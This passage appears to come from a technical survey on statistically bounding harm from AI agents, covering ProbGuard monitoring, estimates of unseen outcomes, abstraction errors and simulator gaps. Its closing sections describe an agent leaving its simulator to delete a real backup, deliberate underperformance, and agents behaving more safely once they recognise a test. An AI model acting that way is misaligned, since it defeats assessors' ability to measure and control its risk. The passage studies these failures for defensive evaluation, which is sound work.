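*Pro2Guard* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), since renamed ProbGuard, applies many of these ideas to agents based on language models. It learns a model from recorded runs, as an assessor would, but uses the model while the agent is working, to intervene before the agent reaches an unsafe state.

ProbGuard translates each recorded run into a sequence of abstract states and counts the transitions between them to build a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to every other. Unlike PCML's model, it has no separate entry for each capability, so it describes how runs usually continue, not what would follow a particular request. ProbGuard also uses Laplace smoothing, which adds a small number to the count of every physically possible transition, so that the model does not treat a transition as impossible just because it does not appear in the recorded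 runs.

The first version illustrates the method with a household agent that might heat a fork in a microwave. One predicate records whether the fork is inside, and another whether the microwave is on. The state is unsafe when both are true. At the start of the task, the learned probability of eventually reaching that state is 4%, just under the example's 5% limit, so ProbGuard does nothing. Once the fork is inside, the probability rises to 34% and ProbGuard intervenes, two steps before the accident. The current version's example is instead an agent that leaves a stove on while it is out of the kitchen.

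A gap of one percentage point between the prediction and the limit means little without a confidence bound. One transition in the microwave model occurred in 31 of 184 cases. The model uses the observed frequency, 17%, as the transition's probability, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 22%.

Wang, Sun and colleagues tested ProbGuard on household tasks in a simulator, using 30 recorded runs per task and an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. When the predicted probability of staying safe fell below a threshold, ProbGuard either stopped the agent or asked it to reflect by adding a warning to its prompt.

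| Intervention | Threshold for staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop | 30% | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stop | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop | 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| stop | 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| reflect | 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting removed 94% of the unsafe runs, but it also removed 82% of the completed tasks. The figures do not show directly how many runs were both safe and successful, because a run can complete its task and still be unsafe, but they do set limits on that number. Without ProbGuard, 59.38% of runs completed the task and 40.63% were unsafe, so at least 18.75% were both safe and successful. At the strictest setting, at most 10.42% were, so ProbGuard also prevented some work that would have gone well. The reflect option looks better, with at least 33.67% of runs both safe and successful.

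The first version also tested AgentSpec, an earlier system that enforces hand-written rules. AgentSpec cut unsafe runs to 19.79% with no loss of completed tasks, which is better on both measures than stopping at the 50% threshold. The current version's table omits this comparison.

The driving results show a similar trade-off. In the first version, ProbGuard with a 50% threshold predicted a collision or traffic violation 0.01 to 23 seconds ahead in all seven test scenarios. In the current version, the same threshold produces false alarms on 75% of safe drives. Intervening only when the predicted probability of staying safe is below 30% removes the false alarms. But at the equivalent setting in the first version, ProbGuard gave a warning in only one of the seven scenarios, about a third of a second ahead.

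*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), an outside systematic review of 38 studies, is cautious about this kind of evidence. It calls runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing safety and cites a 65.37% reduction in unsafe actions from one household-agent study, which is the reduction ProbGuard achieved with the reflect option. However, it notes that the guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. It gives seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings.

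ProbGuard's statistical guarantee also needs a closer look. Its aim is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned probability of reaching the unsafe state differs from the true one by no more than ε. The first version requires the following number of observed transitions from each state:

n ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ′) · [ ¼ − ( |½ − p̂| − ⅔ε )² ]

In this formula, p̂ is the observed frequency of a transition, and δ′ is δ divided by the number of states. With ten states, ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and p̂ = 0.2, each state needs about 1,088 observations.

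This rule bounds the error in each transition, not the error in the probability of reaching the unsafe state. The two errors can be very different, as the agent with two exits showed. The guarantee rests on a theorem about learning Markov chains that includes a further multiplier, (1.1 × B)². B measures how far errors can build up, and it is large when a run can spend a long time in states it rarely escapes. For the agent with two exits, B is 50 and the multiplier is 3,025. Applied to the example above, that multiplier would raise the requirement from 1,088 observations per state to about 3.3 million.

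The current version includes B, but its proof counts B twice, because it divides the permitted error by B and also multiplies the number of observations by B². This error is safe because it only makes the rule stricter than the theorem requires. The reported sample sizes, however, seem too small. Wang, Sun and colleagues found values of B from 1 to 481 for the household models and report that 530 to 100,000 runs would be enough for a guarantee with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With B = 481, the full rule requires more than 10 million observations of each state that has several possible successors.

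For driving, B was between 10 million and 100 million, because the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time. ProbGuard therefore uses a weaker theorem that needs only 185 to 1,016 runs. This theorem covers the probability that the system, beginning in its starting state, fails before it returns to that state. Here, a Markov chain learned by plain counting gives exactly the share of recorded runs that failed, so the model adds nothing to the raw count. The weaker theorem does not cover ProbGuard's more useful predictions, such as the 34% once the fork is inside, because they start in the middle of a run.

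Even the weaker guarantee allows an error of 10 percentage points, so the true risk could be 10% when the predicted risk is zero. The experiments used 30 runs per task, which by the same kind of calculation allows an error of about 25 points. The developers acknowledge that this falls short of what certification requires and present ProbGuard as a monitor that works in practice, a more modest claim that their household results support.

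### Outcomes that no test has shown

Laplace smoothing gives unseen transitions a positive probability, but the size of that probability depends on how much someone chooses to add to each count. If a state has three possible successors, one of them harmful, and 25 runs have produced no harm, adding 1 to each count gives harm a probability of 1/28, or 3.6%. The upper bound from the same data is 11.3%. Smoothing also requires a list of possible transitions, so it assigns no probability to an outcome missing from the list.

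The Good–Turing estimator uses the data themselves to estimate how much is missing:

estimated probability of a new outcome = (outcomes seen exactly once) / (number of runs)

In the 50 runs of "free space", the agent changed nothing in one run and produced each of the other two outcomes several times. The estimated probability that another run would bring a new outcome is therefore 1/50, or 2%. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed the idea while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953 but later forgot Turing's simple justification. One way to justify it is to imagine each run in turn as the last. Its outcome would be new only if it occurred in no other run, so the share of runs with such outcomes estimates how often the latest run brings something new.

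The Good–Turing estimate of the probability of a new outcome depends on how finely the assessor distinguishes outcomes. If the assessor compares every file on the disk, each run probably ends in a unique state and the estimate is 100%. If the assessor uses only three predicates, there are eight possible end states, and the estimate soon falls to zero. When 25 runs produce only two outcomes, each many times, the estimate is 0% even though the data cannot exclude an 11% probability of a third outcome.

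The known error guarantees are also too loose for rare harm. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a result by McAllester and Ortiz that the true probability of a new outcome is usually within √(ln(4/γ)/N) of its average value. With γ = 5% and N = 25 runs, that margin is 42 percentage points, and the estimator adds its own error. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take more than 4 million runs.

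Small samples also make the estimate coarse. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) constructs an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times and the answers not yet seen have a total probability of 21%. The Good–Turing estimate can only be a multiple of 1/15 (about 6.7%), so it cannot equal 21%. The paper proposes a correction that also uses the probabilities of the answers already seen. That may work for a language model whose internals are open, but the assessor of a black-box agent has only the counts.

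Good–Turing methods are more useful for planning tests. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version to estimate how much knowledge language models have not yet expressed. The estimate is based on how many items were seen once, twice and so on, since many rare items in the sample suggest many more outside it. An assessor could use the same method to estimate how many side effects testing has not yet revealed. If it predicts that further testing would reveal dozens more, the capability model is not ready for a hazard search. The estimate doesn't measure how harmful those side effects would be.

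To get a bound, the assessor can return to the formula for a clean record. After learning has finished, the assessor freezes the list of known outcomes, runs a fixed number of new tests, and counts any outcome that is not on the list. If 2,995 new runs produce none, the total probability of all unlisted outcomes, harmful or not, is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. This bound doesn't require knowing what the unlisted outcomes are or how many there are. But a run still counts as clean if the agent damages something that no predicate describes.

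## What the abstraction must preserve

Extra test runs can lower a bound, but they cannot correct the predicates it relies on. A safety claim based on an abstraction has four requirements. The predicates must be able to express the harm. Detailed states that share an abstract state must carry the same risk. The abstract state must include anything in the history that affects what happens next. The data must cover the intermediate states of a run as well as the first and last.

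### Expressing the harm

A capability model cannot represent a harm that no predicate describes, however many runs cause it. The theorems about QACE and PCML assume that the predicates can express the agent's true behaviour, and the assessor has to justify that assumption separately.

A model can easily leave out a danger. Bramblett and colleagues tested a language-model agent in a grid with several lava tiles, but their abstraction gave the positions of the agent and the key only by quadrant. A model with those predicates can record that the agent failed to reach the north-west quadrant, but not whether it wandered about or walked into the lava.

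It seems sensible to choose predicates from a list of harms rather than a list of things the agent can do. Translating those harms into formulas introduces errors. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into PDDL had the right meaning. A correctly translated formula can also contain a faulty predicate. For example, "damaged data with no backup" describes what the server's owner fears only if *backup-exists* is false when the backup is unusable.

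Because the simulator holds the server's full state, the assessor could also list the changes that each request should cause and define a catch-all predicate that becomes true when anything else changes. If the agent erased the security logs, the model would record this even if nobody had thought of the logs beforehand, but only as an unexplained change. Servers write temporary files all the time, so someone would have to sort many harmless alarms from the real ones.

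### Merged states with different risks

Suppose the program that evaluates *backup-exists* checks for a complete copy of the database but ignores its age. Some copies are from last night, while others are stale, meaning that restoring them would lose months of records. As before, the agent damages the data in 5% of migrations, whatever the backup's age. If the only backup is stale, the damage causes an unrecoverable loss.

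| Migrations with a backup present | In tests | In use |
|---|---|---|
| share with a stale backup | 1% | 30% |
| share that damage the data | 5% | 5% |
| share that cause unrecoverable loss | 0.05% | 1.5% |
| probability of the hazard in the model | 0 | 0 |

The rate of loss is 30 times as high in use as in the tests, although the agent has not changed. The model gives zero in both cases because the hazard formula can be true only when there is no backup.

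Suppose the assessor notices part of the problem and adds a predicate, *records-lost*, which becomes true when the data is damaged and no recent copy remains. The predicates can now express the harm, but recent and stale backups still share an abstract state before the migration. Testing therefore gives an estimated probability of loss of 0.05%. At that rate, there is a 22% chance that 2,995 migrations show no loss at all, in which case the upper bound would be 0.1%, one-fifteenth of the true rate in use.

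A formula shows where the error comes from. Verma and colleagues obtain the abstract model by translating each detailed transition into predicates. This determines which abstract transitions are possible, but their probabilities also depend on how often each detailed state occurs:

P(s′ | s, c) = Σₓ w(x | s) · P(s′ | x, c)

The sum covers every detailed state x that maps to the abstract state s, and w(x | s) is the share of visits to s in which the server was in x. In a learned model, those shares come from the tests. The sum is independent of them only if P(s′ | x, c) is the same for every x it covers. Adding the predicate *backup-recent* meets that condition here. The probability of loss is 0 with a recent backup and 5% with a stale one, both in the tests and in use. The assessor can multiply the 5% by the owner's actual share of stale backups, or use it as the worst case.

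PCML's way of testing makes merged states harder to notice. Each query fixes one detailed starting state and runs the agent from it 25 times, so all 25 runs begin with the same backup. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on the reliability of language-model agents, proves that when repeated runs share a hidden condition, the chance that all of them succeed is at least as high as for independent runs with the same average success rate. If 30% of backups are stale, 100 migrations from one randomly chosen starting state have a 70% chance of causing no loss. If each migration started from its own randomly chosen state, the chance would be 22%. An assessor who wants a bound should therefore draw a new detailed state for every run.

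### When merging is safe

A grouping of states is a probabilistic bisimulation if any two states in the same group are both harmful or both harmless, and if each capability is equally likely to lead to any given group from either state. The abstract model then gives exactly the same highest probability of harm as the full system, over any number of capability uses.

The condition about harm matters as much as the one about probabilities. Migrations with recent and stale backups both damage data 5% of the time, but the owner can recover the data only if the backup is recent. An assessor using the original three predicates would find the same damage rate in both cases and might wrongly conclude that merging them was safe.

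Exact bisimulation is rarely practical for a black-box agent. To check it, the assessor would need the outcome probabilities from every detailed state. An agent that reads file names may also behave slightly differently for each name, so few states could be grouped together. It is more realistic to require that the outcome probabilities of merged states differ by at most ε in total variation. The errors then add up over *k* uses to at most *k*ε, as estimation errors do. The assessor can estimate ε by sampling several detailed states from each group and comparing their outcome probabilities, but a rare state outside the sample could differ by more.

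An alternative is to let the abstract model overestimate risk. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) describes abstraction as the use of a smaller model that conservatively approximates the original system. Such a model over-approximates behaviour, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do and perhaps more. For migration with a backup, it would use the 5% risk of the worst merged state instead of the average. The true risk then cannot exceed 5%, whatever the mix of backups. The drawback is false alarms, because an owner with only recent backups also gets the 5% warning.

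Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) reduces the false alarms. A program starts with a coarse abstraction and, as in black-box checking, looks for a route to the hazard that the real system can also follow. If the system cannot follow a route, that route is spurious, and the program refines the abstraction and searches again. As *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) explains, spurious routes appear because a coarse abstraction treats different states as equivalent, so the refinement splits those states. On the server, the search would find that a migration can lose records although a backup exists. The assessor would replay the route with last night's backup, find that the owner can recover the data, and split the state by the backup's age, so that the warning remains only for stale backups.

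*CEGAR for Qualitative Analysis of Probabilistic Systems* (2014) shows that refinement ends after finitely many steps when the system is finite. It can still be slow. For Markov decision processes, finding the smallest counterexample is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. When the agent is a black box, failing to reproduce a route is only statistical evidence that the route is spurious.

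A greater obstacle for capability models is that each refinement starts with an alarm, meaning a route to the hazard found in the model. Neither of PCML's models over-approximates the agent, because both contain only effects seen in tests and expressed in the assessor's predicates. If a stale copy counts as a backup, the search finds no route to the hazard from a server with a backup, so nothing prompts the assessor to split the state. The prompt has to come from outside the model, for example from a direct search that finds a real loss to which the model assigns zero probability.

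*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) builds the abstraction for an AI agent from its execution logs, which saves developers from defining it by hand and could uncover distinctions that people miss. But if every backup in the logs was recent, the logs provide no basis for splitting backups by age.

### Agents that remember

A capability model gives each outcome a probability that depends only on the current abstract state and the capability. This is the Markov property, and an agent with memory can break it. For example, a language-model agent usually rereads earlier requests and its own replies before it acts. Bramblett and colleagues define an agent's behaviour by the environment's starting state and the intent, which leaves no place for memory unless the environment state includes it.

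Suppose the server agent damages the data in 5% of migrations without a backup if it starts in a new session, but in 20% if it has just deleted the backup itself. The probability of an accident in which it frees space and then migrates is 8% × 20% = 1.6%. An assessor who tested migration only in new sessions would calculate 8% × 5% = 0.4%.

Merging states can also break the Markov property even when the agent has no memory. Suppose a server holds one backup from last night and another from last year, and the agent deletes the newer one in 8% of the runs where it frees space. *Backup-exists* stays true, so the abstract state doesn't show the deletion, but the next migration after it has a 5% chance of causing an unrecoverable loss. Adding a predicate for recent backups would fix this case, but not the case of the agent that remembers its own deletions.

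There is some evidence that language models carry behaviour over in this way. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) labels each step of a conversation by whether a given phenomenon is present, and estimates how often each state follows the other. It measures carryover as the probability that the phenomenon stays present plus the probability that it stays absent. If history made no difference, the phenomenon would have the same probability *q* after either state, and the sum would be q + (1 − q) = 1. Averaged across open models, the sum was generally above 1.

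A Markov model can still account for this kind of carryover, as long as the state records whether the phenomenon has just occurred. For the server, the assessor could add a predicate such as *agent-deleted-backup*. The owner could instead start a new session for every request, but this would make the agent less useful for long jobs.

### Testing the Markov assumption

TraceToChain, the program presented in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, tests the assumption on recorded runs. It groups the steps of the runs into states by their features, such as the type of tool and whether the step is a retry, and fits a Markov chain. It then applies two checks. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) compares this first-order chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two:

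ΔAIC = 2(k₂ − k₁) − 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)

ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the two chains, which measure how well they fit, and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of free parameters. A negative value means that the second-order chain fits better by enough to outweigh the penalty for its extra parameters. The other check, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares how many steps successful runs take in the data and in the fitted chain. TraceToChain accepts the fitted chain only if it passes both checks.

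In its developers' tests on artificial data, TraceToChain accepted all 30 sets of runs that came from a first-order chain with five states. Of 15 sets from a second-order chain, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none and AIC rejected all, so an assessor who compared only the lengths of successful runs would have missed the memory every time. By the formula for a clean record, the power of the AIC check, its chance of detecting this kind of memory, is above 82% at 95% confidence. By the same formula, TraceToChain's rate of false rejections is below 9.5%.

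That power applies to strong memory that affects the whole run, for which ΔAIC was between −1,540 and −1,310, far from the borderline. Memory that matters only in one dangerous situation is much harder to detect this way. With five states plus success and failure, a second-order chain has 120 more free parameters than a first-order one, and AIC favours it only if the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty for all of them. Suppose the only effect of memory is that, in the dangerous situation, damage occurs in 20% of migrations if the agent deleted the backup itself and in 5% otherwise. By a rough calculation, it would take about 2,200 migrations from that situation, half of each kind, for AIC to favour the second-order chain. An assessor who already suspected this effect could compare the two kinds directly, and about 150 migrations would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

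None of these results comes from a real agent. TraceToChain also accepted chains for seven agent frameworks, but its developers had generated the runs from the fitted chains, and they say the result does not show that real agents' runs are Markov. They also warn that any grouping of steps combines different memories, tool states and contexts. When a check fails, they advise withholding the reliability estimates until someone has split the data, changed the features or chosen a richer model.

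### What happens during a run

PCML records only the start and end of each run, so it can miss a danger that arises and passes in between. Suppose the server agent can also refresh the backup, and does so by deleting the old copy before writing the new one. A backup exists at the start and at the end, so PCML records no change. If the refresh takes ten minutes and happens every night, the server spends about 61 hours a year without a backup. A disk failure during those hours would destroy everything, but in a simulator where disks never fail, every test would end with a backup in place.

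The missing information is easy to keep, since PCML already translates every step of the run into predicates. By contrast, adding a predicate that stays true once the backup has disappeared can double the number of abstract states, leaving fewer tests for each.

Stopping each run after one change of abstract state would also expose the gap, but it would interrupt the refresh after the deletion. The model would then describe a capability that destroys backups, which is not what the agent does when left to finish. None of these methods would reveal a gap that opens and closes within a single simulator step.

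### Vocabularies learned from skills

Choosing predicates by hand takes effort and can lead to oversights, so researchers have looked for ways to learn them. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) starts from an agent's skills, meaning high-level actions such as opening a door, and constructs symbols that provably suffice to evaluate any plan made of those skills. Each symbol stands for a set of detailed states, such as those in which a skill can begin. *Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez) extends the approach to uncertain outcomes and identifies the symbols that suffice to compute the probability that a plan will succeed.

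A model can predict whether an agent will succeed without predicting whether it will cause harm. On the server, migration needs free space and works equally well with or without a backup. A vocabulary for planning migrations would therefore need *space-free* but could omit *backup-exists*, which would leave the hazard out of the model. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) describes generating high-level plans as the common objective of methods that learn symbols from given skills, so the omission would not count as a fault by that standard. An assessor could adapt the approach by making "the owner can still recover the data" part of every goal, so that the learned symbols would have to distinguish recent backups from stale ones. This would still require someone to identify the harm.

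The theory also relies on simplifying conditions. One is the subgoal condition, which says that the state where a skill ends does not depend on the state where it began. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022), which starts from known symbols and learns the skills, advises against relying on this condition. The server would violate it, since a backup that was stale before a migration is still stale afterwards.

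Learned vocabularies also change with the agent. Konidaris (2015), in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, points out that the skills determine the representation, so new skills require a new one. An update that gave the agent a new skill could leave the assessor with two models that are hard to compare because their vocabularies differ. According to Verma and colleagues, the symbols this approach produces are also not interpretable.

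### Objects that only look alike

Researchers can simplify a model by lifting it, which means replacing particular objects with variables so that one rule covers all objects of a type. A server with ten databases, each with its own *backup-exists* and *data-intact*, needs 21 predicates and has about two million abstract states, but a lifted model could use the same few rules for every database.

Lifting also merges states, and it fails in the same way. Bramblett and colleagues' lifted models fitted poorly because the grid agent's success at fetching the key varied between quadrants with the same connections. QACE's lifted models did transfer to larger problems, but mostly for agents whose planning rules were already lifted, and a language model has no such rules to recover.

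A lifted rule gives one average for all the objects it covers, which can hide a serious danger to one of them. Suppose the agent deletes the backup in 2% of runs for each of nine databases and in 50% of runs for a tenth, called "old-orders". If all ten are tested equally often, the lifted rule gives 6.8% for each. That is too high for the nine and about a seventh of the true figure for "old-orders". A workable compromise is to start with a lifted rule, keep separate counts for each object, and give an object its own rule when its counts differ from the rest.

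### Detail and readability

Verma and colleagues express their models in concepts that the intended users, who may include novices as well as engineers, already know. A hazard search benefits from finer distinctions, but these soon make a model unreadable. PCML's pessimistic conditions list whole abstract states, so with ten predicates, a rule that covered half the states would list 512 of them. PCML stores the conditions as binary decision diagrams, which are compact but easier for programs to use than for people to read.

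Adding detail also requires more test runs, though a well-chosen predicate may require fewer than expected. *Backup-recent* matters only when there is a backup, so it raises the number of abstract states from 8 to 12, not to 16. At a fixed number of runs per state and capability, testing takes 50% longer. That is a modest increase for revealing a loss that occurs in 1.5% of migrations.

The assessor can search for hazards and calculate bounds in the detailed model, then write a shorter summary for the owner in a different vocabulary. Where the summary merges states, it should give the highest bound among them, because an average would again depend on the mix of states in the tests. If the highest bound makes the summary too alarming to be useful, the summary needs another predicate. For example, an owner who reads that migration may lose records in 5% of runs, even with a backup, will want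 to know that the figure applies only to stale backups. The summary can leave out the number of recent backups, because it doesn't affect the risk of a migration.

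## Differences between the simulated test and the deployed agent

Even with well-chosen predicates, a capability model describes how an agent behaves in a simulator. The server's owner needs to know what the agent will do on the real machine, with real administrators, perhaps months after the assessment. Its behaviour there may differ because the simulator was inaccurate, because the agent acted differently in response to being tested, or because an update has since changed it.

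### What PCML needs from a simulator

Bramblett and colleagues require a simulator that can reset to an initial state, return to any state it has already visited, carry out one of the agent's low-level actions, and list the actions available. They also assume that the assessor can read the complete environment state (full observability), which the abstraction function takes as input.

PCML must be able to return the simulator to an earlier state to repeat a query 25 times and to start the next query where the last one ended. If the last query ended more than 100 environment steps from the initial state, PCML resets the simulator instead.

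A virtual copy of the database server meets these requirements fairly well, since ordinary software can save and restore its disk and memory. The assessor has to check what the saved state includes. If restoring it also resets the simulator's random number generator, the same chance events will recur in all 25 runs, which will then provide much less information than 25 independent runs.

Many real tasks involve people and computers outside the machine. An agent may email customers, pay a storage provider or ask a colleague for permission, and restoring a saved copy of the machine does not undo a sent email. The storage provider's computers also hold information that the assessor cannot read. Verma and colleagues left such partly observable settings to future work in 2021, and PCML still excludes them. Hidden information creates the same problem as merged states, because two situations that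 look identical to the assessor can carry different risks.

Developers get around these limits with substitutes, such as a fake mail server or a language model that plays the customer. They can reset and inspect a substitute at will, but it may not behave like what it replaces.

### How simulation errors add up

Suppose that, for every state and capability, the simulated and real outcome distributions differ by at most η in total variation. It is then possible to draw one outcome from each distribution in such a way that the two agree with probability at least 1 − η. Now imagine a simulated run and a real run that start in the same state and follow the same strategy for choosing requests. They agree throughout H uses of capabilities with probability at least (1 − η)^H, and while they agree, either both contain harm or neither does. Therefore

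|P_real(harm) − P_sim(harm)| ≤ 1 − (1 − η)^H ≤ Hη

With η = 0.1% and H = 20, the two probabilities can differ by up to 2 percentage points, which is 20 times the 0.1% upper bound that an assessor gets from 2,995 harmless episodes in the simulator. To limit the difference to 0.1 points, η would have to be 0.005% or less.

A difference of almost 2 percentage points can occur. Suppose the simulated disks never fail, but each use of a capability on the real server has a 0.1% chance of a disk failure that permanently destroys the data. Over 20 uses, the probability of loss is zero in the simulator and 1.98% on the real server. Most simulation errors have a smaller effect because they involve harmless outcomes or partly cancel out, but an assessor who doesn't know where the errors are can't assume this.

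η must also include differences in how the agent reacts. For example, if a real error message is worded differently from the simulated one, the agent may respond with a different command. The bound also depends on what counts as a step. If the 0.1% applied to each system command, and each use of a capability took 50 commands, 20 uses would involve 1,000 steps and the difference could reach 63 percentage points.

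Measuring η precisely enough takes a lot of real testing. Suppose the assessor could pair each real use of a capability with a simulated one under identical conditions and count the mismatches. Showing at 95% confidence that the mismatch rate was below 0.005% would take about 60,000 pairs with no mismatches. But 60,000 real uses make up 3,000 real episodes of 20 uses each. If all of those episodes were harmless, they would bound the probability of harm at 0.1% without any simulator.

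Some methods bound the gap everywhere by assuming more about the system. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) does this for control systems. With a stated confidence, it bounds the distance between a noisy system's average next state and the next state that a noise-free model predicts, for every state and control input. An average can be nearly right even if one outcome in a thousand is disastrous, so this bound does little to rule out rare harm. Guarantees over a whole state space also usually require nearby states to behave alike. It isn't clear what "nearby" would mean on a server, where one word in a file name can change what the agent deletes.

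### Simulated users

Measured gaps are far larger than 0.1% when a simulator stands in for people. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, normally with a language model playing the customer of an airline or a shop. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the customer's role, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative and more uniform in style than the people, and gave all their information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, the simulated customers quietly tried something else, whereas people tended to push back.

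Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity into a score out of 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. One measure is the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. They sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, calculated the gap at each level, and averaged the absolute values so that an overestimate on easy tasks wouldn't cancel an underestimate on hard ones. The average gap ranged from 9.6 to 22 percentage points across 16 of the simulators. Groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points, so much of the gap for the best simulators may be ordinary variation.

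*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a similar study of the shop tasks, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which language model played the customer. Simulated customers made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones, so an assessor couldn't correct the results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

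The human participants were also role-playing. In the larger study they were crowd workers following written instructions, and customers with their own money at stake might differ from the simulators even more than the participants did.

Both studies measured success rather than harm, but the differences in behaviour suggest that tests with simulated users would miss some harms. If a simulated administrator explains at the start that the backup must survive, the test won't show what the agent does when a real administrator forgets to mention it. The test also won't show how the agent responds to an angry order to "put everything back" if the simulated administrator calmly tries something else after a mistake. An assessor can write simulated users who forget, contradict themselves and complain, and compare a sample of their conversations with those of real people. Zhou and colleagues found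 that a more capable language model doesn't necessarily simulate users better. The simulated user also shouldn't judge the results, because GPT-5.1's overall ratings of the agent were too high by 18% of the scale.

### Correcting a simulator with real runs

A few real tests can correct the bias of a simulator. SureSim, a method for evaluating robots that Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, introduced, pairs each of *n* real trials with a simulated trial of the same situation and adds *N* further simulations:

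estimate = average of (real − simulated) over the n pairs + average of simulated over all n + N simulations

The first term measures the simulator's bias. The second gives a precise average from cheap simulations.

In one experiment, a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate had to do the same with other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 real trials alone, the 90% confidence interval for its average score was 0.187 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using SureSim to add 700 simulations narrowed it to 0.16. This took over 25% fewer real trials than reaching the same precision without simulation. With π₀, a more general robot controller, the saving was over 20%.

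These savings depend on how well the simulated results predict the real ones. The correlation between the two was 0.72 for the first robot controller and 0.59 for π₀. When Badithela and colleagues tested π₀ only from three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations brought no benefit. Even with a good simulator, adding more simulations eventually stops helping, because the number of real trials limits how precisely anyone can measure the bias. In an experiment with up to 50,000 extra simulations, the interval stopped narrowing within the first 5,000.

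That limit is severe for rare harm. Suppose an assessor runs 60 pairs on the server and sees no harm in either the real or the simulated runs, so the estimated bias is zero. At 95% confidence, up to 4.9% of real runs could still cause a harm that the simulator fails to reproduce. The assessor would get the same 4.9% bound from 60 harmless real runs without a simulator, and adding a million harmless simulations wouldn't lower it.

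For rare harm, the simulator seems more useful for finding dangerous situations, which the assessor can then recreate on a spare real machine. For example, the assessor could use that machine to repeat the 59 test migrations without a backup.

### The simulator's boundary

All of these calculations assume that a test run affects nothing outside the simulator. Suppose the copied server still holds the real server's login details. An administrator in the test asks the agent to free up disk space, and the agent logs in to the real server and deletes the backup there. The capability model records no change because the abstraction function reads only the simulated disk, and restoring the simulator's saved copy does not recover the real backup.

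A thorough assessment makes such an accident more likely because it involves so many runs. If each run had a one in 100,000 chance of reaching a real system, there would be a 99.95% chance that at least one of the 760,000 runs needed to bound 100 combinations of state and capability would do so. An agent that is good at finding security weaknesses might also get through a barrier that its testers thought was closed.

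The assessor therefore needs separate evidence that the simulator is isolated. The assessor can remove real login details, cut the network connection, and record every attempted connection with a program that runs outside the simulator. An attempt to leave the simulator, even a failed one, is also a finding about the agent. It should have its own predicate so that the hazard search can look for other capabilities that lead to it.

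### Refusals and recognised tests

If the agent declines to wipe a disk, PCML records no change, just as it would if the agent had tried and failed. Suppose the agent refuses in 97 of 100 runs and wipes the disk in the other three. The model gives a 3% probability of wiping the disk, although the agent succeeded every time it tried. A different wording that overcame the refusals could raise that probability to nearly 100%. If the agent refuses every time, the capability may not appear in the model at all. The assessor should therefore save the agent's replies and commands and count refusals separately from failures.

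Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect. A language model can score below its ability when, for example, its instructions suggest that a high score would have unwelcome consequences. It can also behave more carefully when it recognises a test. By 2025, leading language models could distinguish tests from real use with accuracy well above chance, and the output of some during safety tests included comments that the situation looked artificial.

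An agent assessed with PCML has plenty of clues that it is being tested. The algorithm chooses up to 20 requests in a row for the information they will yield, so they don't resemble the requests an administrator would make in a normal working day. A simulated server may have no customers, and simulated users write in a uniform style.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose the agent recognises a share *q* of tests and mistakes a share *f* of real tasks for tests. In the worst case, it never causes harm when it believes it is being tested, and causes harm at some fixed rate otherwise. Then

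harm rate in use / harm rate in tests = (1 − f) / (1 − q)

If the agent recognises 90% of tests (*q* = 0.9) and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests (*f* = 0.1), harm is nine times as common in use as in tests. An upper bound of 0.1% from the tests would then correspond to a bound of 0.9% in use. If the agent recognises 99% of tests, the ratio is 90, and if it recognises all of them, the tests provide no bound. When *q* and *f* are equal, the agent can't tell tests from real tasks and the ratio is 1, even if it suspects a test most of the time.

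Recognising a test matters only if it changes the agent's behaviour. An assessor can look for a change by comparing runs in which the agent says it suspects a test with the other runs, but the agent may suspect a test without saying so. Replaying real requests on a realistic copy of the server should lower *q*, though an assessor who can see only the agent's behaviour cannot reliably measure *q*.

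Another approach is elicitation, which means trying to get the agent's best performance. An assessor might reword the request, provide better tools, allow more attempts or, if the developer permits it, train the agent further on similar tasks. If the agent then wipes the disk, the assessor knows that it can, but if it does not, the assessor may not have tried hard enough.

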